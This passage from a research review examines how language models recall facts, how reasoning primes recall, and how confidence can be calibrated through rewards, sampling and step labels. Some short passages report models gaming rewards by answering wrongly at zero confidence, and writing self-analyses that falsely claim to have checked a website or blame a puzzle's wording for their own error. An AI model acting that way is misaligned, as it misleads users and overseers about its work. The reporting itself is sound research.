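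To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question. They turned off "thinking", the text that many models generate before an answer, so the models could not reason their way to the fact. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right. It counted as known if the model met the same threshold on four questions asked without the passage, two of them reversed. For a sentence about the band Oasis's first concert, a direct question asks for the venue, and a reverse question asks which band played its first concert there.

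The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. Larger models mainly stored more facts. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall stored facts became more common.

The difference is clearest for rare facts. The figures below are for Gemini 3 Pro, on facts from the most visited and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

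| | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from their definitions, since storage requires passing at least one of two tasks, while recall requires passing all four questions. If a model had an 80% chance of passing each task or question, independently of the others, it would meet the storage requirement 96% of the time and the recall requirement only 41% of the time. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller.

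Two other results are harder to explain in this way. Most models recalled fewer answers to reverse questions than to direct ones, yet did no worse on reverse questions when choosing from a list. In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled directly, against 5–20% of the facts that were not stored. The storage test evidently detected, at least in part, which answers the model could produce.

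*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* suggests that the same failures may occur because models store facts separately for separate tasks. A model could then have a fact available when completing an encyclopedia article but not when answering a question, and some of the facts that seem inaccessible would be stored only for another task. The success of thinking favours the explanation of Calderon and colleagues, since a model could hardly recover an answer that its weights did not hold in some usable form. But either explanation implies that recall, unlike retrieval from a lookup table, depends on the situation in which the model first learned the fact.

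When recall failed, the models usually gave a wrong answer, since fewer than 5% of responses were refusals or too vague to grade. The prompts asked for short answers and nothing else, so this figure doesn't show how often the models would decline in normal use. Still, the results show that a model can give a fluent but wrong answer even when the correct fact is in its weights.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the same kind of failure inside smaller models. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights 500 factual questions each. When a model was about to begin its answer with a wrong word, they checked whether its middle layers favoured the first token of the correct answer over the first tokens of similar answers, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. The layers did so in 23% to 43% of these failures, depending on the method used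 to read them, compared with 10% to 15% for a control trained on random labels.

These figures are less certain than they look, because three reading methods agreed on only 10–16% of the failures. So Ruscio and Thompson claim only that a particular method can decode the answer, not that the model believes it.

They then adjusted the last layer's activity so that it supported the correct token as strongly as in the model's successful answers. This made the correct token rank first in 83–92% of failures, though the rate was lower in several models from a newer family, down to 47% in the smallest. The edit can't serve as a remedy because it requires knowing the correct answer. Only 31–38% of the edited responses were fully correct, so a correct first token often didn't lead to a correct answer.

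Ruscio and Thompson studied questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. They copied internal activity from the successful attempt into the failing one, shortly before the late layers. This corrected the first token in 56–89% of cases, while activity from a different question corrected it in at most 12%. Calderon and colleagues found no systematic effect of phrasing across their whole benchmark, so wording and format may make little difference on average. But changing the format can determine whether a model recalls an individual fact.

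### Reasoning before a simple answer

It is easy to see why intermediate steps help with a sum. The benefit for a question like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" is less obvious. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied such questions with three models whose reasoning they could turn on and off, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. (Reasoning here means the same intermediate text that Calderon and colleagues call thinking.)

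They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Accuracy on single answers also improved, but by less. In one set, 90% of the questions are labeled as requiring only a single fact. The few complex questions did not benefit detectably more than the simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts can't be the main explanation for the improvement.

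Reasoning can help a model recall facts by giving it extra computation. A model runs through all its layers for every token it generates, so it does more processing when it writes a longer text before the answer. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length itself contributed. In one example, the model without reasoning gave 2019 as the year the scientist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With the long filler, it gave the correct year, 2018. On one set, longer filler helped more up to about 2,000 tokens and less beyond that, and it never matched real reasoning.

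The other mechanism, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, depends on what the model writes. The model's reasoning on these questions seldom contains a derivation but often contains related facts, which make the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by extracting the facts from each reasoning text, deleting any statement that gave away the answer, and giving the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. These facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length did.

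One of their examples is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong man. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. It also answered correctly when it received the list without the tenth name. Counting to the tenth place is arguably a small inference, but the name has to come from memory. Recall and inference are hard to separate here because the model uses recalled facts to reach another one.

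### Invented facts along the way

Priming is risky because the model generates the helpful facts itself, and some may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the individual facts in the reasoning texts, then compared the final answers.

| Facts in the reasoning | Correct answers, SimpleQA-Verified | Correct answers, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
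| At least one invented or wrong | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably cause both false intermediate facts and false answers, so these gaps exaggerate the harm. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with a false fact still did worse, but the difference appears much smaller than in the table. This comparison is not conclusive either, because they observed false facts rather than inserting them, and an attempt that was already going wrong might produce both errors.

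Still, the result fits the tendency of ordinary language models to treat a date as fact once they have written it, even if the date was a guess.

### What a user believes and what is true

Suppose a user writes, "I believe that the bridge opened in 1926," and asks whether they believe this. The answer is yes, even though the bridge opened in 1962. To answer correctly, a model has to rely on the user's statement rather than the year stored in its weights.

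In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether 15 models could distinguish between belief, knowledge and fact. The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to its abstract, every model had trouble acknowledging a user's false belief. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 64.4%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's dropped from over 90% to 14.4%.

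Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* reports that the most recent models tested were over 90% reliable at judging whether statements were true or false, so ignorance of the facts alone does not explain their errors. It seems more likely that they answered a question about the user as if it were a question about the world. Developers train chat models to correct mistakes, which may have made this worse. Both named models predate the current generation, so the percentages may no longer describe the best systems.

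This is a failure to track where a claim came from, even when the prompt states it. The words "I believe that" identify the source, and reading them requires no recall. A design that stored all its facts in a database could fail in the same way if its inference module gave the database priority over the user's description of their own opinion.

### The accuracy a clean cut could cost

The loss-curvature experiment supports moving facts out of the weights. A model whose memory had deteriorated could still answer from a supplied page almost as well as before, so a separate store of facts could make up for much of the lost memory. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* recommended a similar design in 2021, in which models look facts up in an external memory.

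The experiments on recall suggest that a design would miss many more of the facts that remain in its weights if it accepted the model's first answer instead of letting it think. On WikiProfile, the strongest models miss 11–12% of facts when they can think first and 26–34% when they can't. The loss would be largest for rare facts and reverse questions.

A database doesn't need priming, so it can return the tenth king of Nepal without listing the first nine. With a suitable index, it can find a band from a venue as easily as a venue from a band. But someone must have entered the fact, and the system must turn the user's question into the right query. Forming that query can take inference, for example when the user describes a band by its early concerts without naming it.

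Designers could instead let the inference module query the store several times and use each result to choose the next query. This would preserve some of the benefit of priming, but a false fact retrieved early could misdirect every later step, so the module would need a way to identify reliable facts.

A simulation by Gekhman and colleagues with Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to know which recalled facts are true. Keeping only the reasoning texts that recalled facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it further, to 31.3% and 59.8%. Knowing which facts were true therefore added little more than one percentage point on each benchmark, even with a web search to check them. The gain might be larger for a system that could abstain when it had no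 reliable facts, but the simulation measured only accuracy.

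## Calibrating a single model without separating anything

The simplest alternative to a modular design is to leave the model whole and get it to report how likely its answer is to be right. Facts and reasoning stay mixed in the weights, but if the reported confidence is calibrated, users can still tell when an answer is likely to be wrong. A separate knowledge module is worth building only if it offers more than this.

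### Asking the model to check itself

Researchers at Anthropic tested an early version of the idea in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the word "True", which they called P(True). P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included a few worked examples, and less so without them. It also improved when the model saw several of its own alternative answers before judging one.

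They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. This estimate, called P(IK) for "I know", carried over only partly from trivia to arithmetic and code, where it was poorly calibrated. It rose when the prompt included a document that addressed the question or a hint for a mathematics problem. This is sensible, but it means that the same number rises whether the answer comes from memory, a source or reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues add that their models had no way to distinguish text they had written from text supplied by someone else.

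Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "1962" and "It opened in 1962" counted as one answer. They then measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups. In the simplest version, $P_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, and the semantic entropy is

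$$H = -\sum_k P_k \ln P_k$$

If all ten answers give 1962 as the year a bridge opened, the entropy is 0. If eight give 1962 and two give 1926, it is 0.50. If the answers split evenly across five different years, it is 1.61.

Semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. P(True) averaged 0.70, and ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, averaged 0.69. Semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the research group OATML.

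The method detects only answers that vary. If the training texts all repeated the misprint 1926, all ten answers would agree and the entropy would be 0. Semantic entropy is also not a probability, so a developer would have to convert it into one before checking its calibration.

### A reward for honest confidence

P(True) and semantic entropy both take the model as it is. Developers can instead train it to report its confidence, using reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as accuracy-based tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1.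 If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier penalty for a single answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence earns 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

Suppose the answer's true chance of being right is $p$. The average reward is then

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

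Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when $q$ equals $p$. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the expected results are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

The model therefore scores best by stating its confidence honestly, and the remaining term, $p^2$, rewards giving the most likely answer. If 1962 has a 60% chance of being right and 1926 has a 30% chance, the model scores 0.36 on average by answering 1962 with 60% confidence, and only 0.09 by answering 1926 with 30% confidence.

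Without the reward for correctness, a model could avoid every penalty by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence, the extreme case that Kalai and colleagues had described in theory. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it learned to answer this way.

A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, can have the same effect even when combined with the reward for correctness. The penalty has no upper limit, so an answer with an honest 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. In a small guessing game, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic penalty did not cause this collapse, but it led to slightly worse results than the Brier penalty.

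### Results inside and outside the training domain

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs and normally required facts from two of them. They removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had too little evidence. They tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

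| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

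On HotpotQA, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error, while accuracy fell by about one point, which is within the margin of error. The model rewarded only for correctness almost always gave 90–100% confidence, and its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance at picking out errors.

The separate confidence model in the third row is a copy of Qwen that the researchers trained to judge the first model's answers. This setup separates answering from judging, but not knowledge from inference. It nearly matched the undivided model on HotpotQA. In a second experiment with mathematics problems, the two had the same calibration error, and the separate judge was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar subjects, the undivided model's confidence was more reliable, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly (50.9% against 52.5%).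 Damani and colleagues suggest that the undivided model can use the internal activity that produced the answer, but they did not test this explanation on its own.

An average error of 0.21 on other subjects is still large, and the error varied widely between tests. On the trivia set TriviaQA, it was only 0.06. On SimpleQA, where the model answered 12% of the questions correctly, it was 0.34, so the average confidence may have been as high as 46%. On a common-sense test, the error was 0.30, but the model got 91% right, so most of the gap must have been underconfidence. The model rewarded only for correctness had an error of just 0.09 on that test, because its usual near-certainty suited easy questions.

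Asking for an analysis of possible mistakes did little by itself. When the researchers prompted the correctness-only model to write one, its HotpotQA error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The calibration-trained model's error was only 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. They also tried giving a model half a point for "I don't know", but its error was still 0.31. Such a reward teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half.

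These results support the proposal of Kalai and colleagues, who tested changes to the prompt but did not retrain any model. However, the results come from small models, and with the newer Qwen3-8B, the same training reduced the HotpotQA error only from 0.36 to 0.23. The method also needs questions whose answers can be checked. A developer could reward a model today for its confidence about the year a bridge opened, but would have to wait until 2040 to grade a forecast about its cables.

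### One claim under two prompts

It is also possible to extract a confidence score without training the model or asking it for a judgment. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measure how likely a model is to produce a claim after a prompt that introduces a true statement, and again after one that introduces a false statement. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are these two likelihoods, the confidence is

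$$\sigma\left(\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0} + \ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right)$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of true and false claims the user expects in advance, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts the total into a probability. Srey and colleagues adjust the likelihoods for the length of the claim and average over five pairs of prompts. If the log of the ratio is 0.4 and the user expects as many true claims as false ones, the confidence is 60%.

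Token probabilities fall when a sentence is oddly worded as well as when it is doubtful. An unusual bridge name makes the claim less likely under both prompts, so comparing the two likelihoods should largely cancel its effect. Using both likelihoods raised the AUROC to 0.69, from 0.63 and 0.60 for each alone.

Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages, using models with up to 14 billion weights. The average ECE was 0.115, compared with 0.206 for the best version of P(True), whose AUROC was practically the same. But the average Brier score was 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. In Hindi the ECE was only 0.06, yet the AUROC was 0.58, not much better than chance. The Hindi scores were bunched near 50%, which looks well calibrated on a test where half the statements are true. The method did best in English,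 with an AUROC of 0.78.

The method also needs a prior, the expected share of false claims, as MYCIN's certainty factors do on Heckerman's reading. When Srey and colleagues varied the actual share between 10% and 90% but kept assuming 50%, the ECE rose to about 0.4 at the extremes. When they assumed the correct share, it fell to as low as 0.04. Someone checking a model's answers would rarely know this share beforehand.

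### Recognizing a fact before being able to state it

P(True) and the two-prompt comparison both rely on a model being able to assess a claim that it might not have produced. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied the difference between producing a claim and assessing one, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. They invented facts, such as that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrased sentences about them. After each round of training, they asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

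The models learned to verify invented facts before they could state them. At some stages, a model could name almost none of the answers but judged proposed answers well above chance. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither state nor verify the most obscure figures, could only verify somewhat better-documented ones, and could do both for the best-documented.

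So a model may be able to reject its own wrong answer even when it can't supply the right one, which gives self-checking a basis. Davidson and colleagues also found a case where self-checking fails. They changed the answer to a fact and trained the models on the new version only. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to confirm each answer, they accepted both the old and the new one. Such a model could assign high confidence to both the former and the current chief executive of a company. The training text never stated that the old fact no longer held, and real news often omits this too. A database could avoid the problem by overwriting the entry or dating it.

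### Wrong answers and refusals in frontier models

The most capable models still vary widely in how often they decline a question they can't answer. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 questions in areas such as law, health and software, and deducts points for invented answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declined, out of all those it didn't get right. According to Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly in spring 2026, more than any earlier model, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore answered about 37 of every 100 questions wrongly and declined only 6. The hallucination rate was 50% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

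The latest figure is far lower. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that an unreleased Google model reached 4.2% in November 2026 on version 1.1 of the test, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% correctly. If the model got exactly 45% right and the definition of the rate is unchanged, it answered about 2% of the questions wrongly and declined about 53%. If it got more right, it declined fewer. The report is second-hand and the public cannot yet use the model, but the result suggests that developers can nearly eliminate wrong answers on such questions if they accept enough refusals.

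Longer conversations are harder. HalluHard, a benchmark from Swiss and German researchers, follows each of 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming with two more. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives hallucination rates, without web search, of about 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, both older models. On the research questions, Claude made an error in the reference itself 38.6% of the time, and 83.9% of the time the source didn't support the claim. A model that cites sources from memory can get the provenance wrong as easily as the fact. (Search lowers these rates, but does not bring them to zero.)

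These percentages measure errors and refusals, not calibration. Neither hallucination rate is calculated from stated probabilities, so a model could reach 4.2% by declining to answer whenever its confidence is below some threshold, even if its confidence scores are poorly calibrated.

### One number for two kinds of doubt

Calibration training rewards an undivided model according to whether its final answer is right, so errors in its facts and errors in its reasoning both count against an overconfident score. This is an advantage over a pipeline, in which modules have to pass on a separate probability for each fact. However, small errors in confidence reduce the reward only slightly. A model that reports 80% when the correct figure is 75% loses only 0.05² = 0.0025 in average reward.

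The reward also doesn't depend on where the doubt comes from. Damani and colleagues print several of their model's analyses, which show that a reasonable confidence score can come with a poor explanation. Asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the model invented a name and gave it 25% confidence, while the correctness-only model gave a different wrong name 100% confidence. The lower score is much better, but the model claimed in its analysis that the society's website did not name the winner, although it had not consulted any website.

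In a puzzle about films that five friends had watched, the model did not subtract some films that it had counted more than once. It gave the wrong total with 60% confidence and blamed the puzzle's wording in its analysis. It did better on a question about an actor's nationality, which the supplied paragraphs did not state. It inferred "French" from his French and Italian films, explained this correctly and reported 40% confidence. Three examples are too few to show how often the explanations are right. But the reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, so training gives the model little direct reason to describe the source of its doubt accurately.

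*RL-ARC* (2026) is a later method that also combines correctness with a Brier penalty. It has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. This could help users identify a weak argument, but it would not necessarily distinguish recall from inference, because Gekhman and colleagues found that the reasoning text on factual questions often consists largely of recalled facts.

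The distinction matters when a user has to decide what to check. Suppose the recorded facts about the earlier bridge are only 60% likely to be right. The forecast about its cables should then be 60%, because it would be 80% with the right facts and 30% with the wrong ones. For a second bridge, the records are certain, but engineers know too little about how its cables wear, and the forecast should also be 60%. A calibrated model should report 60% for both. Checking the city archive would move the first forecast to 80% or 30% and leave the second unchanged, but a user who sees only the two 60% forecasts can't tell which bridge to look up.

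## Marking recall steps and reasoning steps in a model's output

A model could help its users decide what to check by marking which of its statements it recalled and which it inferred. One network can write these marks along with the rest of its text, so it needs no separate knowledge module. In a related design, the model marks how reliable each step of its reasoning is, then leaves the unreliable steps out of the answer.

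### Memory and reason tokens

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Ordinarily, nothing in this text marks which parts are remembered facts and which are deductions. In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) introduced two special tokens, one for steps in which the model recalls knowledge and one for steps in which it reasons from that knowledge.

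A special token is an extra entry in the model's vocabulary that ordinary text never contains. A model can learn to use it from worked answers whose steps already carry the right marks, by predicting each mark as it would any other token. When the model answers a new question, it writes a label $\ell$ and then a step $s$, given the question and the steps so far, $x$:

$$p(\ell, s \mid x) = p(\ell \mid x)\,p(s \mid \ell, x)$$

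Because the label comes first, it also influences what the model writes in the step. A statement of fact should be more likely after a memory token, and a conclusion more likely after a reason token. A labeled trace for the bridge might look like this.

| Label | Step |
|---|---|
| Memory | The bridge opened in 1962. |
| Memory | Steel cables on a bridge like this last about 70 years. |
| Reason | The original cables will reach that age in 2032. |
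| Reason | The bridge will probably need new cables before 2040. |

A user could check the first step in the city archive, the second in an engineering handbook and the third by adding 70 to 1962. The fourth is a judgment, which the user could not settle by consulting any document.

Jin and colleagues report that the division improved models' results on benchmarks and helped users find the source of an error. The labels themselves may not have caused the better results. A model that has to write memory steps states relevant facts before it draws a conclusion, and Gekhman and colleagues found that this helps recall even without labels. The reported gains are in task performance and interpretability, neither of which measures calibration.

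### Invented facts with a memory label

Suppose the model never learned when the bridge opened. After writing the memory token, it still has to write something, and it may write 1982. The cables would then reach 70 years in 2052, so the model concludes that the bridge probably won't need new ones before 2040. The labels are the same as in the correct trace. A memory token shows that the next sentence is presented as a recalled fact, but the model can write such a sentence without having stored the fact.

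The label's probability, $p(\ell \mid x)$, is the probability that the next step will be a recall step. A model can assign 99% probability to a step that recalls the opening year, yet spread its probability for the year itself over many values. The labels would therefore not help much with two bridges whose forecasts are both 60%, one because of doubtful records and the other because of poorly understood cable wear. Both traces would begin with a recall step giving the opening year. The user could see from the labels that both years can be checked against the archive, but not which one is doubtful.

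The wording of a chain of thought is generally a poor guide to its reliability. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct chains and 4.55 for incorrect ones. A classifier using only surface features of the text predicted whether a chain was correct with an AUROC of 0.59. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity reached 0.95, and 0.79 from the first step alone. The models therefore had information about their own errors that hardly appeared in their written output, and memory tokens are part of a model's written output. A developer could try to attach the internal signal to each step, although Yuan and colleagues used it to predict whether the whole chain was correct. They could not use it to repair the errors it detected.

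Some steps are hard to classify as recall or reasoning. Calderon and colleagues describe how a model could work out where the band Oasis first played without having stored the venue. It might recall that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club in the 1990s, and that new bands played early concerts there. If it then writes "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk", the sentence looks like a recalled fact but is an inference. If the earlier steps instead helped the model retrieve a stored venue, the same sentence would be recall. Someone labeling the training examples sees only the text and can't tell which happened.

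### Finding the faulty step

A user can use these labels to find the source of an error by looking for the first wrong step and reading its label. If the trace gives the opening year as 1982 instead of 1962, the fault is in recall, and a better source of facts would help. If it gives 1962 but then adds 70 to get 2042, the fault is in the reasoning, and the model needs a calculator.

Other errors are harder to assign. Suppose the city replaced the cables in 2005. Every step up to 2032 is then correct, but the forecast is wrong because the model left out a fact. The trace contains no faulty memory step, so one could call the error a failure of recall or a failure to reason that the repair history mattered.

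The user also has to know which steps are wrong, and finding them takes most of the work. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) counts a step as a factual error if even one claim in it is incorrect or lacks support in established medical knowledge. An annotator model receives the question, the right answer and the whole reasoning chain, and judges each step separately. For every chain with a wrong final answer, human reviewers then split the steps into single claims and check these against medical references.

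Under this rule, a step that repeats an earlier false claim is also an error, but a step that only follows from one is not. "The bridge opened in 1982" would be an error. "The cables will reach that age in 2052" would not count as an error just because it follows from that claim, even though it is false of the real bridge, so an annotator would have to check its date separately. The rule separates the original mistake from its consequences, but a reader who looks only at the labels could miss how much of the later reasoning depends on the mistake.

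### Calibration-Aware Generation

A model that could mark how reliable each step is could use those marks to decide what to include in its answer. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this Calibration-Aware Generation. The method lets the model explore as freely as before in its reasoning, but trains it to include only the more reliable material in its answer. This separates claims the model only tries out from those it asserts, and both groups can contain recalled facts and inferences.

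To make the training data, Luo and colleagues start with a model's ordinary reasoning and answer. An automated checker called VeriScore splits each reasoning step into single claims, looks each one up with a search engine, and calculates the share that the results support:

$$s = \frac{\text{supported claims in the step}}{\text{all claims in the step}}$$

Steps at or above a threshold receive the label "reliable", and those below it "unreliable". Sentences with nothing to verify get a label of their own. OpenAI's GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, keeping what the reliable steps support and softening or removing what depends on unreliable ones. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer.

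The model then trains on about 5,000 questions from the Reddit forum ELI5 to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer in one pass. After training it has no search results, so it must predict the labels from its weights. Smaller models get a second round of training on 3,000 more questions. In this round, they write their own labeled reasoning and answers and learn to match the token probabilities of a larger trained model.

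The threshold rests on the same trade-off as the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. If the reward for including a true step is $u_1$ and the penalty for including a false one is $u_2$, a step is worth including when its probability of being true is at least $u_2/(u_1+u_2)$. Luo and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6, found the best results at 0.4 to 0.5, and suggest that 0.4 is enough in practice. At 0.4, the penalty for a false step is only two-thirds of the reward for a true one. That may suit a benchmark that rewards detail, but an engineer inspecting a bridge would want a much higher threshold. Raising it requires relabeling the steps, rewriting the answers and training the model again.

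The argument also assumes that the share $s$ is close to the probability that the step is correct, but the two can differ widely. If a step makes five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, on average 80% of its claims will be true, but the chance that all five are true is only 33%. With a threshold of 0.4, a step counts as reliable even if the search supports just two of its five claims. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* would class the same step as an error. Yet GPT-5 is instructed to treat reliable sentences as "fully correct and authoritative" and to repeat them without hedging. The model therefore learns to state some doubtful claims more firmly than the evidence justifies.

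### Fewer unsupported claims in shorter answers

Luo and colleagues tested five open models on five sets of questions that call for long factual answers, such as biographies of public figures. They used VeriScore to grade the answers on two measures. Precision is the share of claims that a search supports. Helpfulness is the number of supported claims as a percentage of the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 100%. The averages over the five sets are below. For the three models that received a second round of training, the results are from after that round.

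| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 63.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 65.0% | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 69.7% | 79.4% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 72.5% | 79.9% | 78.8% |

Precision rose by 7 to 10 points in every model. For Qwen3-14B, unsupported claims fell from 37 in every 100 to 28. On biographies they fell from 64 to 52, so more than half of what the model chose to assert about public figures still lacked support. (A claim can be true without a search finding support for it, so these figures probably overstate the errors somewhat.)

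VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the grades, and GPT-5 rewrote the training answers and ran the grading. The trained models may therefore have learned what this grader accepts. But this can't easily explain the whole gain, because a rival method that used VeriScore directly as a reward in reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's precision only to 64.9%.

Training models to abstain did much worse, with 47.3% precision for the same model. Declining some questions shouldn't make the remaining answers less accurate, so the average probably counts a refusal as zero. If so, the comparison doesn't show that the abstaining model made more false claims.

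How much information the filtered answers kept is less clear. In a separate test of efficiency, Qwen3-14B's answers became 61% shorter, while its reasoning shrank by only 3%. If the number of claims fell in proportion, an answer with 63 supported and 37 unsupported claims would keep about 28 supported and 11 unsupported. That would be a large loss of correct information, but the helpfulness score fell by only one point.

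One explanation is that the shorter answers contain more claims per word. Another is that the score stops rising once an answer reaches the expected number of claims, which is the median number of supported claims across all the models' responses. About half of the responses exceed this number, so they could lose correct claims without losing credit. If the expected number is 20, an answer that drops from 40 supported claims to 20 keeps a perfect score. The filter therefore lowers the score only slightly, but it may remove more true claims than the score reflects.

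Luo and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The original Qwen3-14B averaged 67.5 on their combined score, which balances precision and helpfulness. Training with labels in the reasoning but the original, unfiltered answers raised the average to 68.0, filtered answers without labels raised it to 69.7, and both together raised it to 73.1. Labels therefore did little for this model's answers until training also taught it to act on them. In a further test, they changed some labels before the model wrote its answer. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter, which shows that the model uses the labels.

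Filtering can remove a wrong date but can't replace it with the right one. On biographies, filtering alone raised Qwen3-14B's combined score from 43.5 to 54.7. Giving the model relevant documents instead raised it to 87.6, and doing both raised it to 89.9.

### Whether the labels are calibrated

Luo and colleagues measured how well the reliability estimates separated accurate steps from inaccurate ones, using AUROC on two of the five sets. The trained models did better than untrained models of the same size that judged the steps, which is useful evidence that the labels contain information. Despite the method's name, they did not report ECE or a Brier score. The results don't show how often a step marked "reliable" is right, which a user would need to know to read the label as a probability.

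*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2025) measured calibration in long answers by scoring each claim separately, and found that models were worse calibrated on single claims than on whole answers. Averaging over a whole answer can hide this, because an overconfident date and an underconfident place name partly cancel out.

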